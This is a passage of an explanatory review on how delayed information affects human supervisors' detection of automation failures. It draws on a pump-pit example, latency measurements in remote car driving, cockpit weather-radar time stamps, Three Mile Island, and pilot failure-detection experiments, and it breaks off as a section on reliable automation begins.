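# Information delay in human monitoring of automation: how late feedback affects the detection of failures

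## Watching an automated system through late information

In human monitoring of automation, a machine does the work and a person, the supervisor, watches it and steps in when it fails. People work this way in power stations, aircraft cockpits, water networks and spacecraft control rooms. Many supervisors see only a display, which shows the machine as it was some time ago. The information delay is the time between an event in the system and its appearance on the display. This delay can be a fraction of a second on a video link or hours for a distant spacecraft, and nobody can notice a failure on the display until it has passed.

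Suppose a pump drains a pit at an unstaffed site. Water runs into the pit at 40 litres a second, and an automatic controller keeps the pump moving the same amount out. The site reports flow and water level continuously, but each reading takes two minutes to reach the supervisor. At 10:00 the coupling between motor and pump breaks. The motor keeps turning and no alarm sounds, which makes this a silent failure. The supervisor can start a standby pump, which takes one minute to prime (fill with water) and then three minutes to reach full flow. The supervisor's orders reach the site almost at once.

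| Time | Flow at the site (litres/second) | Flow on the display | Extra water in the pit (litres) | Extra water on the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:01 | 0 | 40 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 10:02 | 0 | 0 | 4,800 | 0 |
| 10:03 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 | 2,400 |
| 10:04 | 0 | 0 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 10:05 | 13 | 0 | 11,600 | 7,200 |
| 10:06 | 27 | 0 | 12,800 | 9,600 |
| 10:07 | 40 | 13 | 13,200 | 11,600 |
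| 10:08 | 40 | 27 | 13,200 | 12,800 |
| 10:09 | 40 | 40 | 13,200 | 13,200 |

At 10:00 and 10:01 the supervisor's display shows the pump working normally. At 10:02 the flow reading drops to zero while the level still looks normal, so the flow meter may have failed. At 10:03 the display also shows the level rising, and the supervisor orders the standby pump started. By then the display shows 2,400 litres of extra water, but the actual amount in the pit is three times that. The standby pump starts moving water at 10:04, but the display shows no improvement for the three minutes after the order. In that time an impatient supervisor could conclude that the standby pump had failed too.

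### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, strictly defines it as work in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means measuring the process and correcting it without waiting for the person. The name comes from an analogy with supervising staff, who turn general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary.

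Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reverse the closing doors. This works because the operator watches the doors live. At the pit, the controller works from live readings, but the supervisor, who must catch the controller's failures, gets the same readings two minutes later.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. They expect learning to feed back into planning after a long delay and intervention to feed back into instruction after an intermediate one, but they expect feedback within the monitoring step to have a short delay or none. A two-minute information delay therefore affects the step where they assumed feedback would be fastest.

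### Detecting, diagnosing and correcting

*A rule-based model of human problem-solving behavior in dynamic environments* (Knaeuper and Rouse, 1985) divides the response to a failure into detection, diagnosis and compensation. At the pit, detection means recognising that water has stopped moving when it should not have. Diagnosis means finding out why, since the display reads zero whether a coupling has broken or an intake has clogged. Compensation means getting water out again. A standby pump with its own intake does that in either case, so the supervisor can compensate for this failure before fully diagnosing it.

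Many failures do not allow that, and late information then causes a longer holdup, because the information delay postpones detection once but can postpone diagnosis again with every test. If the supervisor restarts the motor to see whether the flow returns, the answer takes at least two minutes to arrive, so three such tests in a row take at least six minutes.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on March 28, 1979 shows that operators can detect a failure without diagnosing it correctly. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) recounts that a main feedwater pump failed and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, but nothing in the control room indicated this. No instrument showed how much coolant the core held, so the operators judged it from the level in another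 vessel, the pressurizer, and thought it acceptable. They knew from hundreds of alarms that something was wrong, but they settled on several wrong explanations, ignored some readings that did not fit, and took actions that made matters worse. The core partly melted. Their information was missing or misleading rather than late, so the accident is evidence about diagnosis, not information delay. It does show that even after a prompt alarm, the supervisor may still have most of the work to do.

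### Dead time, time constant and information delay

After the order at 10:03 the supervisor waits six minutes before the display shows full flow. Those six minutes have three different causes, for which two Swedish researchers, Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, supply names:

- Dead time runs from the decision until the system starts to respond. At the pit it is the minute of priming. It also includes any command delay, the time an order needs to reach the system, which here is close to nothing.
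- The time constant is the time the decision needs to take effect, here the three minutes in which the flow builds up. Control engineers often use the term more narrowly, for the time in which an exponential response covers about 63 percent of the distance to its final value.
- Information delay runs from the moment the action has taken effect until the decision maker learns of it, here two minutes.

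Brehmer and Elg point out that all three look the same to the person waiting, because in each case some time passes and then the result appears. The person needs more information about the task to tell them apart. A second site might have a live link and a standby pump that needs three minutes to prime instead of one. After the order, its supervisor would see the same flow readings as the supervisor at the first site, with three minutes of zero followed by three minutes of rising flow. But at 10:06 the pump at the second site would only be starting, while the pump at the first would already be running at two thirds of full flow.

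A gradual build-up, or time constant, is easier to recognise than dead time or a late report because it shows as a slope. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder suggest this may be why people in a simulated fire-fighting task coped better with time constants, which they could watch, than with the other two delays, which they had to infer. The task tested control, not failure detection.

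Each delay calls for a different response. To deal with dead time, the supervisor can give the order sooner or the site can keep the standby pump primed, but repeating the order does not help.

When a system has a time constant, the supervisor has to give an order that fits the situation as it will be when the response arrives. Brehmer and Elg give the example of a fire chief, who has to send enough units for the fire as it will be when they get there. At the pit, a standby pump running at 40 litres a second only matches the inflow, so the extra 13,200 litres remain. The supervisor has to order more than 40 litres a second to bring the level down.

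When information is late, the supervisor has to work out the present state from an old reading. At 10:03, the supervisor has to add two minutes of inflow, 4,800 litres, to the 2,400 litres on the display. The supervisor also has to wait before judging whether an order has worked. A supervisor who mistakes the delay for a weak response may start yet another pump, empty the pit and leave the pumps running dry.

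Dead time and time constants begin to count only once somebody has given an order. Brehmer and Elg also define information delay by the effects of an action, but it delays the first sign of a failure too, before anyone has reason to act. For a safeguard, this is probably the most important difference between information delay and the other two. With a live link, the supervisor of the pit would have given the order at 10:01, and the extra water would have stopped rising at 8,400 litres.

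### Four terms for the supervisor's state

Late data is only one reason a supervisor may respond late. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have focused more on the supervisor's own state, and they use four terms that are easy to confuse.

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection of rare signals over the course of a watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its laboratory study to Norman Mackworth's work in 1948. They discuss several possible causes: the observer may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, grow more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop attending to the source altogether.

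*Complacency* is checking a usually reliable system less often than its risks call for. Some researchers infer it only when a person has missed a failure. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) consider this somewhat circular in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Others compare the person's rate of checking with an optimal rate, and by that standard a supervisor can be complacent for years and, by luck, never miss a failure.

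A supervisor who has lost track of what the automation is doing is *out of the loop*, and is then slow to detect trouble or take over. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found no consensus on the term and proposed definitions based on physical control and monitoring. They place a driver who watches the road without steering "on the loop", between in and out of it, and the supervisor of the pit can never be closer to the loop than that driver.

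*Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Cummings and colleagues take these three levels from Mica Endsley's 1995 work. Late information makes foreseeing harder, because the pit supervisor has to project two minutes ahead just to estimate what is happening now.

The terms overlap in practice. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, treat declining vigilance and disengagement from the task as two separate contributors to being out of the loop. The word "delay" can also mean different things in this literature. In their experiment, it meant the wait between events that required a response, which they varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The events appeared on the screen as they happened, so the information delay was practically zero.

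### Late evidence and unused evidence

A delay in the data postpones the evidence of a failure, whereas a lapse of attention means the supervisor misses evidence that is already available. At the pit, the zero appears on the display at 10:02. Before then, the display shows no sign of the broken coupling, and even the most alert supervisor would see a healthy pump. A supervisor who misses the zero once it appears has had a lapse of attention.

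If the supervisor takes a phone call at 10:01 and looks back at the display at 10:10, the failure has gone unnoticed for ten minutes. The link accounts for two of those minutes and the phone call for the other eight. An alarm set to sound when a zero reading arrives could have eliminated most of the delay from the call, but none of the delay from the link. A faster link could have eliminated only the link's two minutes.

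An investigator who has only the site's own log cannot make this division. The log records the failure at 10:00 and the order at 10:03, so the attentive supervisor in the original case looks three minutes slow. The display's record shows that the first abnormal reading arrived at 10:02 and that the supervisor used the remaining minute to rule out a dead flow meter. Either problem can affect a supervisor without the other, but they may also worsen each other, since people have less reason to look at a display that is always out of date.

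How much the two-minute delay matters depends on how much room is left in the pit. If it has room for 20,000 litres, the attentive supervisor prevents a flood despite the late readings. If it has room for 4,000, it overflows 100 seconds after the coupling breaks, and live readings would not have prevented this because the standby pump would still have been priming. If it has room for 10,000, the delay determines the outcome. The pit overflows seconds after 10:04, but an equally alert and skilled supervisor with live readings would have kept it from filling.

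## Measuring how old the information is

In the example of the pit with room for 10,000 litres, an assumed information delay of two minutes made the difference between the water overflowing and not. At a real site, someone has to measure the delay, and timing a message across the network can miss most of it.

### From the event to the screen

Information about a failure goes through several stages before the supervisor can see it. A sensor has to respond to the change, and a computer at the site has to process the reading. The reading may then wait in a queue, cross a network, and wait again until the screen next refreshes. Anyone measuring the delay should start by listing all of these stages, because unlisted stages tend to be left out of the total.

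Sensing is easy to overlook because it happens before there is any data to time. At Three Mile Island, the stuck relief valve let hot water and steam into a drain pipe, and the pipe's high temperature was one of the signs that the valve was open. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later testified that he attributed the readings to leftover heat. He knew the valve had opened and expected the pipe to take some time to cool. A thermometer on a slowly cooling pipe gives a reading that depends partly on the past. If the crew had known how long the cooling should take, they could have told leftover heat from a continuing leak. They had difficulty diagnosing the cause of the heat because of the pipe's slow cooling, not because of a delay in any data link.

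The measurement should start when the event happens. Many systems timestamp a reading when a computer receives or forwards it, which leaves out any earlier delay. To include that delay, the tester can cause an event, such as stopping a pump or lighting a lamp in front of a camera, and record its time with a separate instrument. The measurement should end when the change appears on the supervisor's screen, which can be noticeably later than when it reaches the supervisor's computer.

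Measuring a one-way delay requires a clock at each end, and any difference between the clocks causes an equal error in the result. If the clock at the sending end is 30 seconds fast, a two-minute delay is measured as 90 seconds. Some testers avoid the problem by timing a round trip on one clock and halving it, but that works only if both directions take equally long.

The tester should also keep every measurement, not only the average. If 99 readings take two seconds to arrive and one takes five minutes, the average is about five seconds and the median is two. A supervisor who saw only those two figures would not expect a five-minute delay. The tester should record messages that never arrive too, because leaving them out removes the worst cases.

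### Timing a remotely driven car

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, applied most of this procedure to a car that a person drives from a distance over a mobile network. Latency is the engineers' word for delay, and they measured two kinds:

- Glass-to-glass latency runs from an event in front of the car's camera to its appearance on the remote driver's monitor. It is the information delay of the video.
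- Motion-to-motion latency runs from the moment the remote driver starts turning the steering wheel to the moment the wheel in the car starts turning. It combines the command delay with the time the car's own steering needs to respond.

End-to-end latency is the sum of the two. To measure it, they mounted a gyroscope, which senses rotation, on each steering wheel and connected each gyroscope to a small computer. When somebody turns the wheel at the remote station, the computer there records the time. When the wheel in the car follows, the second computer records the time and switches on an LED in front of the camera. The video of the LED travels back to the station, where a light sensor on the monitor detects the flash. The calculation is then:

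end-to-end latency = (car wheel moves − station wheel moves) + (flash appears on monitor − LED switches on)

This sum leaves out the short delay between the car wheel's movement and the LED switching on, because that delay comes from the instrument rather than the car.

Both computers set their clocks by a pulse that GPS receivers deliver every second. This kept the clocks within about 3 microseconds of each other on average, and within 13 microseconds at worst. An earlier version of the instrument synchronised its clocks over a network, usually to within 0.3 or 0.4 milliseconds, though the error could rise to 4 milliseconds. For a pit with a two-minute delay, either method would be far more accurate than necessary.

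Provost and colleagues checked how much delay the instrument itself added. They put both gyroscopes on the same steering wheel and the light sensor directly in front of the LED, so the true delay was practically zero. The instrument still measured a delay of 3.9 milliseconds on average and 7.8 at most, nearly all of it from detecting the wheel's movement. That is under 1 percent of the average delay they later measured in the car.

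For the field test, the researchers parked the car in Luxembourg, put the remote station in a nearby building and took more than 100 measurements on each of two commercial networks. The table gives the medians, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the measurements) in brackets.

| Latency in milliseconds | 4G | 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-to-glass | 202 (20) | 190 (22) |
| Motion-to-motion | 318 (61) | 311 (49) |
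| End-to-end | 516 (65) | 498 (56) |

5G made little difference, as expected, because this type of 5G still relies on the 4G core network. Delay differed considerably between the two directions. On 5G, the mean end-to-end latency was 499 milliseconds. Half of that would be an information delay of about 250 milliseconds, but the directly measured delay was 193 milliseconds.

They then divided those 193 milliseconds among the stages of the video link.

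| Stage | Milliseconds | How they arrived at the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 120 | Remainder after subtracting the other stages |
| Preparing the picture in the car | 39 | Interval between frames plus measured processing time |
| Mobile network | 15 | Average picture size divided by data rate |
| Processing at the station | 10.5 | Direct measurement |
| Monitor | 8 | Half the time between screen refreshes |

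A tester who timed only the network would have measured just 15 of the 193 milliseconds. For commands, the network accounted for about 10 of the 306 milliseconds between the two steering wheels, while the car's steering and its controller took roughly 270. A faster network would therefore have done little to reduce the half-second delay.

The figures for the camera and the steering are less certain than the rest because they are what remains after subtracting the other stages, so they include any error in those stages. The calculation uses half the refresh interval for the monitor, which is the average wait, but the full 30-millisecond interval for the frames. If an event also waits half an interval on average for the next frame, about 15 milliseconds should move from the preparation stage to the camera. The camera would still be by far the largest source of delay, and a similar camera plugged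 directly into a computer took at least 100 milliseconds.

A badly placed time stamp had a much larger effect. With the group's earlier instrument, the median motion-to-motion latency was close to 800 milliseconds on both networks. That instrument recorded when a magnet on the steering wheel passed a fixed sensor, not when the wheel began to move, so a jerky turn could delay the stamp. Provost and colleagues think this explains why the earlier result was higher than the new one, which was just over 300 milliseconds.

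Their results describe a good connection under favorable conditions. Cables between the gyroscopes and the computers made driving tests difficult, so the car stood still, and the results don't show how moving through the network would affect the delay. The software also accepted a measurement only if the light sensor fired exactly once, so a run in which the video froze for the whole of a flash would have been left out of the data. The study measured equipment and did not test how well anyone drove or noticed failures, although a half-second delay is long enough to make remote driving harder.

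### Data age

Besides the information delay, a supervisor who glances at the screen needs to know the data age, which is how old the displayed information is at that moment. The data age equals the current time minus the time when the system took the newest displayed reading.

Take a system that makes a reading every T minutes and needs d minutes to deliver it. A reading is already d minutes old when it appears. It stays on the screen and gets older until the next one replaces it T minutes later, by which time its age has reached d + T. The age then drops back to d and starts rising again. Because it rises steadily, its average lies halfway between the two extremes:

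average data age = d + T/2

With d = 5 and T = 5, the age runs from 5 to 10 minutes and averages 7.5. A reading from 12:00 appears at 12:05 and stays until 12:10, so at 12:09 the supervisor sees the state of the system nine minutes ago. The information is always at least five minutes old in this case, though people could easily take "updated every five minutes" to mean that it is never older than that.

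The delay before a failure first appears can be calculated the same way. A failure that begins at 12:01 is first included in the 12:05 reading, which appears at 12:10, nine minutes after the failure began. A failure that begins just before 12:05 also appears at 12:10, but only about five minutes after it began. If failures are equally likely at any moment, their information delay has the same range and average as the data age. A failure that begins and ends between two readings may never appear.

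The formula also helps decide what to improve. Taking a reading every minute instead of every five would lower the average age from 7.5 to 5.5 minutes and the maximum from 10 to 6. Cutting the delivery time from five minutes to one would lower the maximum to 6 as well, but the average to 3.5. More frequent readings could not help at the original pit, where readings are continuous, so T is zero and the data is always exactly two minutes old.

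Irregular updates make the average age higher than the formula gives. If the gaps between readings alternate between one minute and nine, the average gap is still five minutes, but the supervisor spends nine minutes out of every ten in a long gap. During a long gap, the data is on average 4.5 minutes older than when it arrived. With delivery still taking five minutes, the average age rises to 9.1 minutes and the maximum to 14. For gaps of any length, the average age is the delivery time d plus the mean of the squared gaps divided by twice the mean gap. Because the gaps are squared, a few long interruptions can raise the average age more than many short ones.

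### Cockpit weather radar

All these calculations depend on the time stamp being right. US pilots who used radar pictures in the cockpit saw a misleading age printed on the display.

The pictures come from NEXRAD, a network of weather radars on the ground. A service provider combines scans from many sites into a single image, or mosaic, and transmits it to aircraft. In June 2012 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, issued a safety alert about the age shown on the display, which it revised in 2015. The displayed age counts from when the provider creates the mosaic, not from when the radars scan. In extreme cases, which the NTSB did not consider typical, the oldest data could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicates.

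The data in an image can be up to 20 minutes older than the displayed age, according to the board's announcement in HeliHub's *NTSB Issues Safety Alert on Limitations of In-Cockpit Weather Radar Displays* (2012). An image marked as five minutes old could in the worst case contain data from 25 minutes ago. CNN's *NTSB* (2012) did not make this distinction when it described images "up to 20 minutes old".

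The displayed age is lower than the true age of the data partly because collecting and processing the scans takes time. If a radar scans a storm at 12:00 and the provider completes the mosaic at 12:06, a pilot who looks at 12:07 sees an age of one minute, although the storm data is seven minutes old. Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* explains that a new mosaic also does not necessarily contain new data from every site. A provider can therefore send a mosaic every five minutes, each with its age reset, while part of the picture stays the same.

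The NTSB cited two fatal accidents in which the cockpit's weather radar images were marked as one minute old but were up to five to eight minutes behind the weather. These figures come from the board's announcement, reproduced in ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar*. One of the accidents was a helicopter crash in which the data was about five minutes old, according to CNN.

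*NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, gives more detail about the other accident. On December 19, 2011, the pilot of a Piper Cherokee Six was diverting around bad weather near Bryan, Texas. His last three weather images probably each showed an age of one minute, but they were actually six, seven and almost eight minutes old. They probably also showed his route clear of rain. The aircraft flew into a developing shower and broke up, killing all five people on board. The NTSB thought the pilots in the two accidents might have misunderstood the age of the images, which is a weaker claim than saying that the misunderstanding caused the crashes.

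Publicity about the problem did not end such accidents. In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, former NTSB investigator Roger Cox reports finding 13 accidents in the board's database whose analysis mentioned NEXRAD. The most recent killed three people near Bishop, Georgia, on March 3, 2020. A controller had given the pilot a heading, but he preferred to fly through a gap he believed he could see in a line of storms. His radar picture may have been ten minutes old or more, and the line, moving at 25 knots, would have traveled about four nautical miles in ten minutes. The gap was no longer there. The NTSB concluded that he had relied on outdated weather information. Cox doubts that the delay was the whole explanation, since research has found that pilots also misread radar images for other reasons, and sharper images may encourage them to try flying between storms.

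The pilots in these accidents were judging the weather, so the cases concern situation awareness rather than the detection of automation failures. But the time-stamp error could occur in any monitoring system. At the pit, a computer that stamped each reading when it reached the supervisor's office would make two-minute-old data look new. A system that combines several readings into one picture should keep the time of the oldest one so that the display can show it.

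### Delay that grows during a failure

A constant delay is fairly easy to allow for. At the pit, the supervisor only has to add two minutes of inflow. If the delay varies, no single correction works, and the supervisor needs a correct time stamp on every reading. Readings may also arrive out of order. When nothing arrives, the supervisor cannot tell whether nothing has happened or a report is still on its way.

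The most dangerous variation in delay comes from load, the amount of data competing for the same link, computer or printer. A serious failure can set off many messages at once, so this delay tends to be longest when the supervisor most needs the information. The remote car's video had a mild form of this problem. The largest compressed pictures were more than twice the average size, and at the measured data rate one would take about 36 milliseconds to cross the network, compared with 15 for an average picture.

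The alarm printer at Three Mile Island was a much more serious case. Its record of the alarms fell behind, though missing and misleading readings did more to confuse the operators. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes of the first pump failure. *Three Mile Island*, a set of teaching notes from Hanover College, gives the period as two minutes and the printer's speed as one item every four seconds.

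If exactly 100 alarms arrive at an even rate over two minutes, the printer manages 30 lines in that time and leaves 70 waiting. Those 70 lines need another 280 seconds, or about 4.7 minutes. The last alarm goes off two minutes after the first but appears on paper almost seven minutes after it. Every extra minute of alarms at this rate would add 2 minutes and 20 seconds to the delay. In general, when a alarms arrive per minute and the printer can handle only p, the delay after t minutes is:

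delay = (a/p − 1) × t

The printer also stays behind after the burst ends. If ten new alarms a minute keep arriving, the backlog of 70 lines shrinks by only five a minute and takes 14 minutes to clear.

The actual backlog may have been far longer. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, puts it at an hour and says an operator cleared it by dumping the alarm logs, which destroyed almost all the data from a 90-minute period. At one line every four seconds, an hour's backlog is 900 lines, but the burst in the calculation accounts for only 70. If both figures are right, alarms must have kept arriving faster than the printer could print them long after the first two minutes. Neither figure comes from the official investigation, so the calculation is better evidence of how a queue grows than of what the operators could see at a given minute.

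Alarms also sounded and flashed in the control room, so the operators did not depend on the printer to learn that something was wrong. But there were so many alarms that Craig Faust, one of the operators, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. A prompt printout could have helped the crew work out which alarm came first and so diagnose the problem. It is uncertain whether they would have found the stuck valve any sooner, because they also discounted evidence that arrived on time.

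A tester who sent such a printer a single alarm on a quiet day would have measured a delay of about four seconds. To find the delay during an accident, the tester has to send as many alarms as an accident would produce and time how long the last one takes to print.

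## How quickly people notice failures when information is current

After evidence of a failure reaches the screen, the supervisor still has to notice it. At the pit this took little time, because the flow reading fell from 40 litres a second to zero. Most failures in the experiments below were less obvious. People with live instruments took from one second to more than four minutes to respond, and they missed some failures altogether.

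Noticing time runs from the moment a failure becomes visible to an attending supervisor until that person recognises it. Researchers can rarely measure this exactly, so they usually time from when they introduce the failure to when the participant speaks, presses a switch or takes over. This response time also includes any wait before the failure has a visible effect and the time the participant takes to choose and carry out an action. Researchers also set a time limit after which they count a failure as missed. The limit was 30 seconds in one of these experiments and six in another, so their miss rates are not directly comparable.

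### Passive failures and drifts

Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968), in *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, tested 18 experienced pilots in a simulated Boeing 707 with frosted windows. An autopilot flew the landing approaches. The pilots had to call out any failure and disconnect the part of the autopilot that had failed. The researchers used two main kinds of autopilot failure:

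- In a passive failure, the autopilot stopped correcting either the aircraft's pitch (nose up or down) or its roll (tilt to one side).
- In a slow drift, the autopilot also moved the controls gradually, so the aircraft began to pitch or roll when it should not have.

The pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures and 5 of 216 drifts. These totals combine three levels of warning, and the level made a large difference to how many passive failures the pilots missed.

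| Warning | Passive failures missed | Mean response to passive failures (seconds) | Drifts missed | Mean response to drifts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 72 | 15.68 | 2 of 72 | 7.15 |
| Caution light | 16 of 72 | 14.34 | 2 of 72 | 6.82 |
| Caution light and a panel naming the fault | 2 of 72 | 8.43 | 1 of 72 | 7.18 |

Drifts were easier to notice because the aircraft visibly did something wrong. After a passive failure, the aircraft stayed close to its course until wind or turbulence pushed it off, and the pilots had to notice that no correction had come. By the time the pilots responded to a roll failure, the aircraft had tilted about 9 degrees on average after a drift but only about 3 degrees after a passive failure, even though the passive failure had usually lasted much longer.

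The average of 15.68 seconds probably leaves out the 21 failures that the pilots never caught. If each of those counted as 30 seconds, the average would be about 20 seconds. Even 15.68 seconds is a long time so close to the ground, since the failures began at 450 feet or lower and the aircraft descended an average of 146 feet before the pilots responded.

The caution light alone brought little improvement, because it signalled a failure but the pilots still had to find out what had failed. The panel showed which part had failed, and the pilots disconnected it by pressing the lit switch. The simulated monitor took five seconds to detect a failure before it lit the panel, so the pilots needed only another two to three and a half seconds.

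All these results come from pilots who were watching for failures. Each flew 39 approaches with a failure on every one, and Vreuls and colleagues thought the pilots must have realised this very early. A pilot who has not seen an autopilot failure in years would probably do worse.

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, tested pilots in conditions closer to ordinary flying. They told the pilots that the study was about routine autopilot use, and in the first of two experiments they spaced the failures 13 to 15 minutes apart. The 29 pilots in the first experiment and the 24 in the second flew a simulated Piper Malibu, a small single-engine aircraft. Some pilots took part in both and had reason to expect failures the second time, but they performed much like the newcomers.

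In the second experiment, the most obvious failure rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees a second. Every first response came within 4.9 seconds, and the median was 3.1 seconds. When a failure made the nose drift down at 0.2 degrees a second, the median first response took 12.5 seconds and the slowest took almost 74.

Recognition took longest when the attitude indicator failed. This instrument shows whether the aircraft is level, and it slowly began to show a false right bank. The autopilot followed the reading and banked the aircraft to the left. The median pilot took 35 seconds to recognise the general problem, and one took 263 seconds. The pilots were slow partly because they would normally have seen the bank on the instrument that had failed. Even so, the median pilot had the wings level again after 22 seconds, helped by a faint horizon between the clouds. Like the supervisor who starts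 the standby pump, many pilots compensated for the failure before they had diagnosed it.

### Noticing a failure without solving it

Response times can be long even when people notice a failure quickly. In the first of Beringer and Harris's experiments, the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees a second. The 18 pilots who disconnected it straight away took 5.9 seconds on average. Another ten first held the aircraft by hand against the autopilot, or used a button that suspended it, and took 26.3 seconds on average to disconnect it, though they had obviously noticed the failure well before then. Some pilots said they preferred to fly through a mild failure while they worked out what was wrong.

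Even the quicker group was slower than the regulators assumed. In US certification tests of the time, the test pilot generally allowed one second to detect an obvious failure in cruise and another three before starting to recover. In those four seconds, a small aircraft rolling at 15 degrees a second reaches a 60-degree bank.

Slow diagnosis was most dangerous when the pitch trim ran away. Trim holds the nose at a chosen angle so the pilot does not have to keep pressing on the controls. In the second experiment, a faulty motor kept driving the trim nose-down. The autopilot at first held the nose up, which hid the failure. The median pilot acted after 6.1 seconds, usually by disconnecting the autopilot, but the motor kept running. Only pulling its circuit breaker stopped it, which took a median of 16.1 seconds.

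Thirteen of the 24 pilots failed to recover, and the researchers froze the simulator because the aircraft was flying too fast or was about to hit the ground. A warning tone made no clear difference. Seven of the 12 pilots with the tone failed to recover, compared with six of the 12 without it. In the first experiment, two pilots had not heard the tone, possibly because of hearing loss. The tone could speed up detection, but it did not indicate that pilots should pull a circuit breaker.

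### Controlling or watching

Automation turns someone who used to control a system into someone who watches it. Researchers have disagreed about whether this makes the person worse at detecting failures.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, argued that there are good reasons to expect people who control a system to be either better or worse at detecting its failures than people who only monitor it. People who control a system know what inputs they have given and can compare them with what happens. They can also feel their hands working differently when the system changes. But controlling takes attention away from looking for failures, and people who adapt well enough to a fault may cancel out its visible effects without noticing it.

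To test this, Wickens and Kessel had five student pilots keep a cursor on a moving target with a control stick, or watch a simulated autopilot do it. Normally the stick's position mostly set the cursor's speed. During a failure it mostly set the cursor's acceleration, which made the cursor harder to control. The students had to press a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't press it within six seconds, the cursor returned to normal and the failure counted as missed.

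All five students responded faster when they were controlling than when they were watching. But with no other task to do, they detected on average only 48 percent of the failures while controlling and 69 percent while watching. They gave false alarms slightly less often while controlling, and after allowing for this, the researchers concluded that controllers were faster and only slightly less accurate. The gap in detected failures is large enough to matter when a failure must be caught within six seconds.

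Later experiments showed a clearer advantage for controlling over watching. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, reports that Kessel and Wickens found controllers both faster and more accurate. They thought the feel of the stick explained this advantage, but a stick without resistance did not make detection worse. People who had first controlled a system by hand were also better at detecting its failures under an autopilot, but practice at watching gave no such benefit to people who later took control.

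Ephrath and Curry found the reverse in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (1977). According to Gawron, 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility. They flew by hand, on autopilot, or with the autopilot controlling only one axis. They took longer to detect a failure in an axis they were controlling by hand, and they missed failures only in those axes.

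Gawron quotes Rouse's 1981 suggestion that controlling helps people detect failures if it gives them cues they would not otherwise have and the workload is low enough for them to use those cues. Otherwise, it only takes attention away. In Wickens and Kessel's task, the failure changed how the cursor responded to the stick, so controllers had a direct cue and little else to do. In Ephrath and Curry's task, the failures pushed the aircraft off its path, which a watcher could see just as well, and landing by hand was hard work. Workload may not explain the whole difference, however, because Ephrath and Curry concluded that controlling affected detection separately from the workload it caused.

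Other results support Rouse's point about attention. Vreuls and colleagues also made the pilots' instruments fail, usually with a small warning flag on the instrument. Pilots who were only watching the autopilot missed 2 of 216 such failures. Pilots controlling pitch by hand missed 24 of 216, and those controlling roll by hand missed 34 of 216. The comparison is not quite fair, because the pilots flying by hand had always just experienced an autopilot failure, while those only watching had not.

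Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found a similar benefit from freeing attention. Participants steered a target, managed fuel and watched four gauges at the same time. When the computer took over either the steering or the fuel, they responded faster to faults on the gauges, though the benefit shrank with practice.

A more recent experiment, *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), compared the two roles directly. Twenty professional pilots flew a simulated twin-engine aircraft by hand and on autopilot. The problems they had to detect were in the aircraft, not the autopilot, which kept working and partly hid them by compensating.

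In one problem, an engine gradually lost all its power over 60 seconds. The pilots noticed after an average of 20.4 seconds when the autopilot was flying and 20.8 seconds when they flew by hand. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 pilots first noticed a falling reading on an engine gauge. When flying by hand, only seven did, and the other 13 first noticed that the aircraft was turning and tilting. The freedom to look around while on autopilot seems to have made up for the missing feel of the controls.

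In the other problem, ice slowly made the aircraft pitch up, and no instrument showed this directly. The pilots took an average of 69.8 seconds to notice when flying by hand and 77.7 seconds on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On autopilot, eight of the 20 pilots noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it, as Wickens and Kessel had warned could happen.

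The control column moved whenever the autopilot moved the elevator, so pilots holding it could feel the autopilot compensating for the ice. Only two of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column did not notice the problem until the stall, compared with six of the other seven. Those with their hands on the column noticed it 23 seconds earlier on average. However, the pilots chose where to put their hands, and the more careful ones may have chosen the column. The comparison still suggests that people monitoring automation can get some of the cues they would have if they were in control.

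Again, noticing a problem did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. All the pilots identified the engine failure, but only six named icing as the likely cause of the other problem. Several suspected a jammed elevator or shifting cargo.

### Reliable automation

In the experiments so far, people usually had one main thing to watch. Supervisors often have other work, and they may stop checking a machine that seems to run well without supervision.

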